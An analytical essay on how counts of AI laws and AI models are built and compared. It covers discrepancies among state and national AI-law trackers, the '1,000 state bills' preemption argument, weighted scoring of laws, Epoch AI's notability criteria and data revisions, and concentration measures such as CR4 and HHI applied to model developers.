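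The NCSL figure in circulation, cited by the technology site Built In as more than 100 AI laws in 38 states, covers only the first half of 2025. It is fairly close to NYU's count at the same point, when Babwah Brennen had 121 laws in 39 states. NYU's total then grew by 31% in the second half, so NCSL's half-year figure is not comparable with the other trackers' annual totals. NCSL's count of states also grew. According to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), an AI-written summary of a legislative hearing, an NCSL staff member said that roughly 45 states had adopted AI measures in 2025, out of more than 1,200 bills. MultiState has a similar number of bills, 1,208.

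Trackers with narrower definitions report much smaller numbers. The Transparency Coalition (2025), a group that follows AI legislation, had counted 73 laws in 27 states by late October, out of nearly 600 bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), an annual review from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills that affect private companies and listed 20 as enacted. Nine of those 20 had passed both chambers but still needed a governor's signature. MultiState later recorded six of the nine as law. The other three, all from California, are missing from its list of new laws with mandates on private companies. "Enacted" can therefore mean different things in different trackers, and this matters most in the autumn, when California's governor has many bills to sign or veto.

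The gap is much wider over a longer period. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that directly or indirectly affect private developers and users of AI. The AI Index counts 330 for the same years, about 12 times as many.

Trackers can deal with such differences by publishing a broad and a narrow count side by side. The University of Denver's tracker separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" ones, where AI is part of a law about something like health care. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* reports 657 core bills introduced in 2025, a little over half of MultiState's total. The paper's check on coverage is much less convincing. The center compared its bills with NCSL's database and reports that its method captures every bill that appears in both sources.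 This would be true of any tracker, because a bill that the tracker missed couldn't appear in both. A more useful figure would be the share of all NCSL's bills that the tracker captures.

### Series that ended

Some series in the 2025 edition have no successor in the 2026 policy chapter. They include counts of parliamentary mentions of AI, which Stanford HAI put at 1,889 in 2024, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023; AI bills proposed in the US Congress, which rose from 171 in 2023 to 221 in 2024; and national AI laws outside the G20.

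The loss of the data on proposed bills is especially unfortunate because it put the number of federal laws in context. Congress passed four AI laws in 2024, about 2% of the number proposed. If it passes four in a later year, readers will want to know whether members proposed 50 bills or 500.

The series on witnesses at congressional hearings continues, but it can't replace the count of proposed bills, because committees decide whom to invite, while any member can introduce a bill. There were 131 witnesses in 2023 and 102 in 2025. A chart that switched from bills to witnesses after 2024 would show a fall caused mostly by the change of unit.

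The older edition also had a series on state deepfake laws, based on data from the advocacy group Public Citizen. Extending it would have been awkward because Stanford HAI's own numbers conflict. For the number of additional states that adopted rules on election deepfakes in 2024, the chapter's highlights give 15 and the main text gives 12.

An outsider could continue the count of proposed federal bills by searching Congress's records for the same phrase, but should first repeat the search for 2024. If the result is close to the original 221, the new figures can follow the old ones. If it is, say, 260, the methods differ, and the outsider should use the new search for both years.

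### Joining series

These cases suggest a short procedure for anyone who wants a long series from several reports.

1. Record the source, edition, period, area and definition next to every number. "204 AI laws" is of little use without "116 countries and territories, 2016–24, AI Index 2025".

2. Compare the years that both series cover before joining them. For the states, the 2026 edition implies 416 − 150 = 266 laws up to 2024, against 265 in the 2025 edition. The ratio is 1.004, so the series can be joined as they stand. For national laws, dividing each country's newer total by its older one gives 0.93 for the United States, 0.25 for Russia and 2.5 for Japan. The newer totals include an extra year, but that can't explain such a wide spread. No single conversion factor would work.

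3. If the two versions don't match, use the newer one for its whole length. The 2026 edition's national series goes back to 2016, so a chart of G20 laws doesn't need the older figures at all. If the two differ by a steady ratio and the newer one starts later, multiply the older figures by that ratio and label them as adjusted.

4. Calculate growth only within one source, and within one edition unless the overlapping years match. Taking 2024 from one state tracker and 2025 from another can give anything from 10% (131 to 144) to 61% (99 to 159).

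5. For state laws, compare odd-numbered years with odd-numbered years, or leave out the four states that meet only every other year.

6. Where two series have no years in common, leave a visible gap between them. Nobody can tell how much of the jump is real.

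## Judging what a count of AI laws says about regulation

Even a consistent count of AI laws can reveal little about regulation, because laws vary widely in how they affect AI companies, and some may not affect them at all. Stanford HAI warns in the 2026 edition that volume is "not a measure of significance", since one major law can outweigh dozens of narrower ones. Judging how much this matters requires reading some of the laws.

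### Four laws that each count as one

These four are among the state laws that Stanford HAI describes in its last two editions:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it does about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts technology funding act (2024) | No private company | Gives state government $25 million for AI, out of $1.26 billion |
| New York social media act (2024) | Social media companies | Very little; they must publish their terms of service |
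| Montana Right to Compute Act (2025) | Mainly the state government | Limits future restrictions on computing, including AI |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Requires them to prevent algorithmic discrimination |

The New York act regulates companies, which must send reports to the attorney general and can face penalties, but its subject is social media.

Montana's act restricts the government, but it also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy and a way for humans to override the system.

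Colorado's law is the only one of the four that most people would readily call AI regulation. It covers decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care, requires regular impact assessments and lets consumers appeal. According to *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Colorado's legislators then spent two years trying to scale it back and delay it. They passed the 2025 delay in a special session after failing to agree on a rewrite, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies. If the text of the delaying law contains "artificial intelligence", it counts as a second AI law and raises Colorado's total, even though it gave companies more time.

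Courts can also weaken a law without changing the count. In October 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked a California law on election deepfakes two weeks after the governor signed it. A count of laws passed that year would still include it.

### What the counts miss

The gaps are largest in the national series, which leaves out the EU's AI Act. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI hoped to add supranational bodies later, but the 2026 charts have no entry for the EU, which is itself a G20 member. The same chapter's timeline of major events does include the Act's first bans, which took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which followed in August.

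Adding an entry for the EU would be easy but wouldn't help much, because the AI Act would count as one law, the same as Argentina's total.

China also has a total of one, the same as Argentina, Canada and India. Its binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services came from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies, not from the National People's Congress. The AI Index has a separate series for American agency rules but none for Chinese ones, so a comparison of American and Chinese laws depends heavily on which branch of government writes the rules. Japan's main AI law of 2025 promotes research and use and sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, yet Japan's total of ten laws makes it appear to regulate ten times as much as China.

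Governments can also apply older laws to AI. In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, in part because Google had trained its chatbot on French news content without notifying the publishers. France's count doesn't include this fine, although it was a bigger intervention than many of the laws in the series.

### Federal regulations that remove rules

Stanford HAI reports 59 federal AI regulations for 2024 and 58 for 2025. These totals don't show that federal policy turned toward deregulation in between.

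The mix of agencies behind the total did change. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most AI regulations, 14, and the next two agencies issued seven each, so the Executive Office of the President issued at most seven, compared with 28 in 2025. The number of regulations it had no part in fell from at least 52 to 30, a drop of at least 42%, assuming staff counted the same way in both editions.

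Stanford HAI describes five of the 28 presidential actions. These five speed up data center construction on federal land, promote AI in schools, support exports of American AI, remove barriers to AI development and challenge state AI laws. Only the data center order sets many conditions for companies, such as security and labor standards, and these apply to firms that lease federal sites.

The order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds one to the count of federal regulations even though its purpose is to reduce the number of AI rules that companies have to follow. It sets up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, has the Commerce Department list the laws it finds too burdensome, and ties some federal funding to states' cooperation.

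### The claim about 1,000 state bills

The most consequential use of a raw count so far has been in the fight over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill. In *1,000 AI Bills*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, most of them in the states, and called on Congress to either override state rules or pause new ones. Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, cited the figure before a House committee the same month (The Washington Times, 2025), and the institute's explainer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, also cites it.

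On May 14, the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025), which opposed the moratorium, put the year's total at about 550 AI bills. By June 20, a PolitiFact article republished by Poynter (2025) cited the same organization for more than 1,000, at least 75 of them already adopted or enacted. A wider definition or a backlog seems a more likely explanation than legislators introducing 450 AI bills in five weeks so late in the year.

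The description of the bills changed as the figure spread. Frazier and Thierer had called them "AI-related" and acknowledged that some only proposed studies, promoted AI in government or protected a right to compute, though they thought most would regulate in some way. After the Senate dropped the moratorium in July, the law firm Goodwin, in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), wrote that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, described them as more than 1,000 proposed "AI laws".

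When Donald Trump signed the order against state AI laws in December, White House adviser David Sacks said that over 1,000 bills to regulate AI were moving through state legislatures at the time, according to FedScoop. Most of those legislatures had already adjourned, and MultiState counted seven states still in session on November 21. By March 2026, Sacks was citing 1,200 bills for the new year, Hayden reports.

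Goodwin's version can't be right, even if there were 1,000 bills, because the House text barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI and exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy. Study committees, research grants and right-to-compute acts would therefore have gone ahead.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*. Adler estimated that roughly 40% weren't really about AI, that roughly 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, and that roughly 80% of state bills never become law. Multiplied together, these estimates give:

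1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 12 laws

This estimate assumes that bills with duties for developers pass as often as other bills, which is doubtful, but it is still close to the actual count. MultiState's November analysis groups ten of the year's new laws under mandates on developers, and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models, later brought the total to eleven.

*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a critique from the Consumer Federation of America, starts from a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them by August. A tracker limited to bills that apply generally to private organizations had 56 bills, six of which had passed. Winters and Weiland also point out that 1,000 bills would be only about 0.4% of the bills state legislators introduce in a year. This comparison is less useful,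 because a company's costs don't depend on the number of bills on other subjects.

Their reply to the charge that Democratic states dominate AI policy has the same flaw as the claim they attack. They report that 136 of the 219 new laws (62%) came from states that Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only 12th. But these figures count every law equally, and the data end on August 11, before California's governor signed several major AI bills in September and October. On MultiState's list of 26 laws that impose duties on private companies, California passed eight, more than any other state, and states that Trump won passed nine (35%).

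The case for a federal standard doesn't rest only on the number of AI laws. Frazier and Thierer also argue that if even a handful of states passed laws like the RAISE Act as it then stood, with annual outside inspections, developers could need different auditors and different metrics in each state. Adler replies that critics should name the contradictions between state laws instead of implying them with a total. This seems right, because whether laws conflict depends on their contents. In June 2026, Congress was still debating whether to override state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft that month that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

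### Sorting laws by legal effect

The simplest improvement on a raw count is to sort the laws before counting them. For each enacted law, a coder records who has to act differently because of it (nobody, government agencies, individuals or companies), whether it adds, removes or postpones a duty, and the date from which the duty applies. A reader can then count only what is relevant, such as duties on companies that are in force today.

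MultiState did a version of this for 2025, and MultiState's year-end update sorts all 144 new laws:

| Main effect | Laws |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 |
| Put duties on private developers or deployers of AI | 28 |
| Contain no mandates | 27 |
| Put duties only on government | 22 |

Of the new laws, 28, or about a fifth, put specific duties on companies that build or use AI. That is 2% of the 1,208 bills that legislators introduced. Most of the 28 are narrow. In the November version, which had 26, the largest group was 15 laws on deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their business) in particular fields, including five on health care and one on food delivery. No state passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination like Colorado's. Virginia's legislature came closest, but the governor vetoed the bill.

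The other four-fifths include laws that regulate users instead of companies. Most of the deepfake laws, for example, forbid people to do certain things with AI.

The sorting also involves judgment calls. MultiState mentions a Texas law that requires AI apps and websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, but leaves it off the list of 26. Montana's act is also missing, though it imposes a duty on operators of critical infrastructure. Yet the list includes a Utah law that mainly extends an earlier act until July 2027, and a Colorado law that allows schools to contract for facial recognition under certain conditions.

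Other organizations count these laws differently. Hayden analyzed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in 12 states, with rules specifically for developers or deployers. The Future of Privacy Forum lists 27 laws from 14 states for the same period. Both three-year totals are close to MultiState's figure for 2025 alone, so the definitions must differ a good deal. All three still agree that only a small minority of laws place direct duties on AI companies.

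### Density, intensity and significance

Political scientists had already faced this problem with environmental regulation. In a 2012 article, Christoph Knill, Kai Schulze and Jale Tosun distinguished policy density, the number of policies and instruments a government has in place, from policy intensity, which is how strict those instruments are and how much they cover.

To measure density, a researcher lists the possible instruments in a field, such as bans, audits, disclosure rules and subsidies, and records which ones are in force each year. The AI Index's state series counts laws as they pass, so it isn't quite a density measure. If three laws each added a disclosure rule for chatbots, the series would rise by three, but a researcher who treats chatbot disclosure as one instrument would record one.

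Measuring intensity requires a setting that can be compared across laws. Environmental rules often have one, such as a legal limit on emissions, but AI laws seldom do. One exception is the deadline for platforms to remove reported intimate images. The federal Take It Down Act gives them 48 hours and the Texas law gives them 72, so the federal act is stricter on this point. Coders can compare maximum fines or the number of companies covered in the same way.

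The number of AI laws can stay the same while the obligations on companies change. When Colorado postponed its AI Act, the state had as many AI laws as before, but companies faced weaker obligations in early 2026 than they had expected.

Another approach is to count only important laws. The political scientist David Mayhew did this in *Divided We Govern* (1991) to study whether Congress passes fewer of them when different parties control Congress and the presidency. Mayhew used journalists' reviews from the end of each congressional session to find laws that seemed important at the time, then used later judgments by policy specialists to add laws whose importance became clear only with hindsight. The final list had 267 laws from 1946 to 1990, and Mayhew found little difference in the number passed under divided and unified government.

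The AI Index already contains something like the first sweep. Its timeline of major policy events in 2025 includes seven new state laws, under 5% of the 150. Four are from California and one each from Montana, Texas and Utah. The timeline leaves out the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed late in the year and which MultiState puts among the year's headline laws. A second sweep could fix such omissions, but specialists would need a few years to see which laws had made a difference. The inclusion of Montana's act also shows that a significant law isn't necessarily a strict one.

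### Weighted scores

A weighted score keeps all the laws but gives some more points than others. The AI Policy Tracker (2026), a website that doesn't name its publisher, ranks states on consumer AI legislation with this formula, which it then adjusts for how recent and how broad the laws are:

score = 3 × enacted laws + pending bills − vetoed bills

These weights depend on how far a bill has progressed, not on how strict it is. A state with one strict law gets 3 points before the adjustments, while a state with no laws and four pending bills gets 4.

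A rubric instead scores each law's contents on set questions, and the researcher decides how much each question is worth. Suppose Texas and California had passed only these five laws from MultiState's list. "Broad" and "narrow" are MultiState's categories. The strictness points are invented for this example: 1 for a duty to disclose or report, 2 for a required precaution, and 3 for a ban on a use of AI.

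| State | Law | Breadth | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | HB 581: sites with tools for making sexual AI images must verify ages | Narrow | 2 |
| Texas | SB 1188: health practitioners must review AI output before adding it to records | Narrow | 2 |
| Texas | SB 815: no automated denials in reviews of medical treatment | Narrow | 3 |
| California | SB 53: large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks | Broad | 1 |
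| California | AB 853: platforms may not knowingly host generative AI that lacks required hidden labels | Broad | 2 |

Texas wins on the raw count, three laws to two. The other results depend on the weights:

| Method | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | **3** | 2 |
| Broad laws count double | 3 | **4** |
| Strictness points only | **7** | 3 |
| Strictness points, doubled for broad laws | **7** | 6 |
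| Strictness points, tripled for broad laws | 7 | **9** |

Whether California ranks above Texas depends on how many narrow laws a broad law is worth. If that number is b, California's score without strictness is 2b, which puts it ahead of Texas when b is above 1.5. With strictness, California's score is 3b, and b has to be above 7/3, or about 2.3. Someone who thinks a broad law is worth two narrow ones will therefore rank California first if they ignore strictness and second if they count it.

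Small disagreements between coders can also change which state ranks first. SB 53 requires developers to implement their safety frameworks, not just publish them, so another coder might reasonably give it 2 points. With broad laws counting double, California would then have 8 points and take the lead from Texas. A coder could also reasonably call SB 53 narrow, since only a few companies are large enough to be covered.

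No calculation can settle the right weights, because they depend on what one considers regulation to be. A researcher can at least publish the score for each law, have two people code the laws independently, and report the weights at which the ranking changes. A state's lead is a solid finding if it holds under every plausible weighting, but in the example it does not.

### The case for raw counts

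Raw counts have some advantages over weighted scores. They take less work, which is why the AI Index can cover fifty states over ten years, while a weighted score requires someone to read every law. They are also easier to check, because an outsider can repeat a phrase search, while a strictness score depends on the scorer's judgment. And the person counting has fewer chances to bias the result, which is valuable when nearly everyone who analyzes state AI laws has a position on federal preemption.

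Counts of AI laws also work fairly well as a measure of attention. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI compared how often parliaments mentioned AI with how many AI laws they passed, and found that countries with more mentions generally had more laws, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia were exceptions. MultiState likewise treats the growing number of bills as a sign of policymakers' interest. A legislature that approves a study committee, a grant program and a deepfake ban in one year is clearly paying attention to AI, regardless of what it requires of companies.

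A raw count can track the growth of regulation if the share of laws that put duties on companies stays about the same. The AI Index has 49 state laws for 2023 and 150 for 2025. If a fifth of the laws put duties on companies in both years, the number of such laws rose from about 10 to 30, and the raw count shows the right growth rate. But if the share fell from 40% to 20%, the number rose only from about 20 to 30, and the raw count makes a 50% increase look like a tripling. The share may have changed, since the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 review describes lawmakers moving away from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules. Coding all 49 laws from 2023 and a random sample from 2025 would take a few days and show whether it has.

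## Counting frontier models and calculating how concentrated they are

As with AI laws, counting AI models requires deciding which ones qualify and who gets credit for each. The AI Index lets Epoch AI decide which models qualify.

### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if there is reliable documentation that it exists, it includes a component that learns, and someone has actually trained it. It then marks the model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

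- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- staff's judgment that it is at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria

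The cost threshold rises with the training cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model cost $300 million to train, a new one has to cost at least $3 million to qualify on cost alone. The benchmark criterion is much easier to meet. Epoch AI recognizes a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a reputable peer-reviewed publication. It also accepts other evidence. For example, it treats the weather model GraphCast as state of the art because of comparisons on a weather database.

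A model can meet some of the criteria sooner than others. Its training cost is fixed by the time it comes out, and a popular product can reach a million users within weeks, but 5,000 citations usually take years. In the first year or two after release, the criteria therefore favor companies with large budgets and popular products.

Epoch AI's coverage is also uneven. It has recorded 1,801 language models and 536 vision models since 2018, but says its coverage of specialized fields such as audio generation is probably worse. It tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

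When a developer releases several versions of a model, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute, but adds others if they are notable in their own right. A company that releases many distinct versions can therefore get more entries than one that releases a single large model each year.

### Who gets the credit

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A paper with nineteen authors in California and one in Toronto would count once for the United States and once for Canada. Stanford HAI may apply this rule loosely. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet the United Kingdom's total for 2025 is one model, so most of Google's models apparently count only as American.

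When it classifies models by sector, Epoch AI labels a model an industry-academia collaboration if at least 30% of the authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia. If a model's paper has eight company authors and two university authors, only 20% come from academia, so the model presumably counts as an industry model.

The AI Index counts DeepMind's research under Google, while Epoch AI's database treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organizations. Anyone who ranks developers from the database without merging these names will get a lower figure for Google than the AI Index does.

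In the February copy of the data, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Of the other eight, five were collaborations between companies and universities, one came from academia, and two came from other bodies. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one model each, behind the United States, China and South Korea.

The policy chapter of the same edition uses Epoch AI's wider dataset, which includes smaller and less prominent models. By the end of 2025, this dataset had 1,618 American and 849 Chinese models. The regional totals add up to 3,685, more than the 3,545 models in the database in June 2026, so some models must count toward more than one region. The United States and China together have 67% of these attributions, compared with 90% of those for notable models in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the wider figures are cumulative, but it suggests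 that development is less concentrated outside the notable models. The true spread is probably wider still, because Stanford HAI names six language models for African languages that the wider dataset leaves out.

### How far the counts move

The AI Index publishes its figures soon after the year ends, when Epoch AI is still finding that year's models. The 2025 edition used a copy of the database from March 2025, and the original 2026 edition used one from February 2026. Both editions chart the number of notable models by how developers released them, which gives two totals for each year:

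| Year | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |

The total for 2024 rose by 61% in eleven months. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI had reported a fall in notable models that year and suggested that it might reflect larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches. The number fell by 44 in the older data (from 105 to 61) but by only 21 in the newer data (from 119 to 98), so delayed data entry accounted for more than half of the reported decline.

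The totals for 2018 to 2020 fell, which late additions can't explain. Epoch AI may have raised its citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000, which would mostly remove older models because newer ones rarely have that many citations. But the documentation's changelog, whose last entry is from July 2025, doesn't list a new threshold.

The figures for countries changed even more. The 2025 edition listed 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. The original 2026 edition reports that the number of new models fell in all major areas in 2025, when the counts were 50 and 30. If that is right, the revised 2024 figure for China must be above 30, more than twice the number first published. Comparing the 2025 counts with the first published 2024 counts would then falsely show American output rising by a quarter and Chinese output doubling.

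For 2025, Stanford HAI's web summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives the April counts of 59 American and 35 Chinese models, while the original chapter gives 50 and 30. A citation of "the 2026 AI Index" therefore doesn't show which pair someone used.

The total for 2025 will probably keep rising. If it grew as much as the total for 2024 did, the 95 models in the February copy would become about 153. That much growth is far from certain, because Epoch AI may have caught up on an unusual backlog in 2025. Still, a comparison of the newest year with the previous one is likely to show a fall, or too small a rise, almost regardless of what developers did. It is fairer to compare counts taken equally long after each year ended, such as the first published figures for 2024 (61) and 2025 (95). These show a rise of 56%, though the comparison would be misleading if Epoch AI searched harder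 in the second year.

### Industry's share against academia's

Universities produced most notable models until 2014. According to Scientific American's account of the 2025 edition, industry's share was under 20% before 2006, 60% in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024.

The long-run change is too large for selection to explain, but selection probably explains part of the one-year jump of almost 30 percentage points. Stanford HAI warns in the 2025 edition that its count of zero academic models for 2024 means only that Epoch AI had not yet identified any, and that academic work often takes years to gain recognition. If ten academic models from 2025 later became notable and nothing else changed, industry's share for that year would fall from 91.6% to 82.9%.

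Industry's share would be 91.6% whether one company or 87 companies had made the industry models, so measuring concentration requires counting each producer's models.

### Calculating concentration

Three measures of concentration are common. All use each producer's percentage share, written here as s₁ for the largest producer, s₂ for the second largest and so on.

The four-firm concentration ratio (CR4) is the combined share of the four largest producers:

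CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of all the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large producers more weight. A producer with a 20% share adds 400 points to the HHI, while two with 10% each add 200 in total. The HHI is 10,000 if one producer makes everything.

The effective number of producers turns the HHI into something easier to picture:

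effective number = 10,000 / HHI

If n producers have equal shares, each has 100/n percent and the HHI is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. The effective number is therefore the number of producers with equal shares that would give the same HHI.

In the original 2026 edition, Stanford HAI charts 20 organizations with notable models in 2025. Their totals add up to 90:

| Organization | Models | Share | Points added to HHI |
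|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 21.1% | 446 |
| Google | 12 | 13.3% | 178 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 12.2% | 149 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7.8% | 60 |
| xAI | 5 | 5.6% | 31 |
| DeepSeek, LG AI Research, Tsinghua University | 4 each | 4.4% each | 59 |
| ByteDance, Meta, Moonshot, University of Illinois, Z.ai | 3 each | 3.3% each | 56 |
| MiniMax, Nvidia | 2 each | 2.2% each | 10 |
| Five others | 1 each | 1.1% each | 6 |
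| Total | 90 | 100% | 995 |

CR4 = (19 + 12 + 11 + 7) / 90 = 54.4%

effective number = 10,000 / 995 ≈ 10

By this count, notable models were as concentrated as if ten organizations had each made a tenth of them. OpenAI alone accounts for 45% of the HHI. The CR4 does not reflect OpenAI's lead over the next three organizations. If the top four had each made an equal number of their combined 49 models, the CR4 would still be 54.4%, but the HHI would fall to about 903.

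But the total of 90 attributions is too low. There were 95 models, and each of the five collaborations between companies and universities involves at least two organizations, so a full list should have at least 100 attributions. South Korea has five models in the chart by country, while LG, the only South Korean organization in the chart by organization, has four. The chart by organization probably shows only the top 20. In that case, the missing organizations have one model each, because the ones at the bottom of the chart have only one. Adding ten such organizations lowers the CR4 to 49% and the HHI to 816, which is about what 12 producers of equal size would have.

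Leaving out universities and nonprofits has the opposite effect. The 15 companies in the list have 80 attributions, which gives a CR4 of 61% and an HHI of 1,216, equivalent to about eight companies of equal size. The effective number of producers can therefore reasonably range from eight to 12 on the same data.

The revision between February and April made less difference. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together had 44% of the models in both copies.

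The choice of period matters much more. From 2014 to 2025, Google made 191 notable models and OpenAI made 59, but in 2025 alone OpenAI made more than 1.5 times as many as Google.

Stanford HAI also writes that frontier systems are increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations. Its first published counts support this, at least for notable models. The four largest producers had 24 of 61 models in 2024, or 39%, and 49 of 95 in 2025, or 52%. These are shares of all notable models, because the charts omit some organizations. The 2024 figure is uncertain, though. The chart in the 2025 edition gives Google seven models and Alibaba six, while the text beside it gives them six and four, which would lower the top four's share to 34%. Epoch AI has also since added dozens of models from 2024, which could raise or lower the share depending on whether they came mostly from the leaders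 or from smaller producers.

The same formulas work for countries. The seven in the chart for 2025 have 89 attributions between them:

HHI = 10,000 × (50² + 30² + 5² + 4 × 1²) / 89² ≈ 4,330

This is equivalent to 2.3 countries with equal shares. Grouping producers by country can only raise the HHI, because combining two producers with shares a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab. The higher HHI for countries therefore doesn't mean that they are more concentrated than companies in any interesting sense.

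The same rule gives an upper limit on concentration in the wider dataset, for which Stanford HAI reports totals for the United States, China and six regions. Treating each region as a single country gives an HHI of about 2,880. Counting the countries separately would give a lower figure, so the wider dataset is clearly less concentrated by country than the notable models of 2025.

### Why merger thresholds don't transfer

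People who calculate an HHI often compare it with the thresholds that US competition authorities use. Under *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. Companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence.

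As the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, these thresholds make a merger presumptively unlawful in a market of seven firms of roughly equal size. Each firm has 14.3% of the market, so the HHI starts at 1,429. Merging two of them adds 2 × 14.3 × 14.3, or about 408 points, which raises the HHI to 1,837. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, the threshold was 2,500 and the required increase was 200, so a merger between firms of roughly equal size met both only if the market had five or fewer firms.

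The thresholds therefore depend partly on policy and have changed before, but the 2023 versions stayed in place after a change of administration. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson confirmed in an agency announcement that the guidelines remained in effect. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess mergers involving AI.

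An HHI of 995 is weak evidence of low concentration, even though it is below 1,800, because the agencies calculate shares of a relevant market, which requires working out which products compete with each other. Epoch AI's list of notable models can include chatbots, video generators and weather models. A customer who needs a weather forecast can't switch to a video generator, so one developer could dominate a real market while having a small share of this list. The HHI could also overstate concentration if several developers with one model each compete closely with the leader.

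A developer's share of models also depends on how many separate models it divides its work into. If OpenAI had released 10 notable models in 2025 instead of 19, with the same customers and revenue, the HHI would have been 831 instead of 995.

The merger test can give odd results when applied to model counts. If OpenAI and Google merged, the HHI by model count would rise by 2 × 21.1 × 13.3, or about 563 points, to 1,558. That is below 1,800, but the merged company would have 34% of the models, so the merger would be presumed illegal under the 30% test. Regulators would certainly examine such a merger, but they would look at what the two companies sell and to whom, and give little weight to their combined total of 31 models.

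When market shares are hard to measure, the guidelines allow the agencies to count significant competitors instead. This is closer to counting models, but the agencies would still have to define the market first.

The thresholds are even less suited to the HHI of 4,330 for countries. American developers compete with one another, so the United States' large share doesn't mean customers have few suppliers.

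### Moving the frontier

The results depend on whether one counts all notable models or only frontier models. In *Data on AI Models* (2025), Epoch AI defines frontier models as the top 10 by training compute, but its current download page and the guide to the database's fields use the top five. According to the guide, the database contains 138 frontier models, about 4% of its entries.

This kind of ranking adjusts as the technology advances, while a fixed threshold includes more models every year. Only two models released in 2020 used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, but Epoch AI counted over 40 released in 2023. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and Epoch AI warns that regulators who rely on such a threshold will have to raise it or deal with a large number of models.

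Other definitions are based on capability, such as those that select the models with the best benchmark results. These definitions would include some small but efficient models that a compute threshold could easily exclude. For example, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the values a model learns in training) than xAI's Grok 4 but comparable results on several benchmarks. Definitions based on compute build in some concentration, because only organizations with a great many chips can train models that qualify.

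Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The list ends in mid-2025, so it describes an earlier frontier, but it names every model and makes the calculation easy to follow. OpenAI has eight of the 33, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have two each, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

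CR4 = (8 + 6 + 5 + 2) / 33 = 63.6%

HHI = 10,000 × (8² + 6² + 5² + 5 × 2² + 4 × 1²) / 33² ≈ 1,368

This is equivalent to about seven equal producers, compared with ten for the notable models. By company home country, the United States has 26 models, China four, France two and Saudi Arabia one. The American share is 79%, compared with 56% of the notable models of 2025, and the HHI by country is about 6,400. Alibaba, the third-largest producer of notable models in 2025, has no model on the list.

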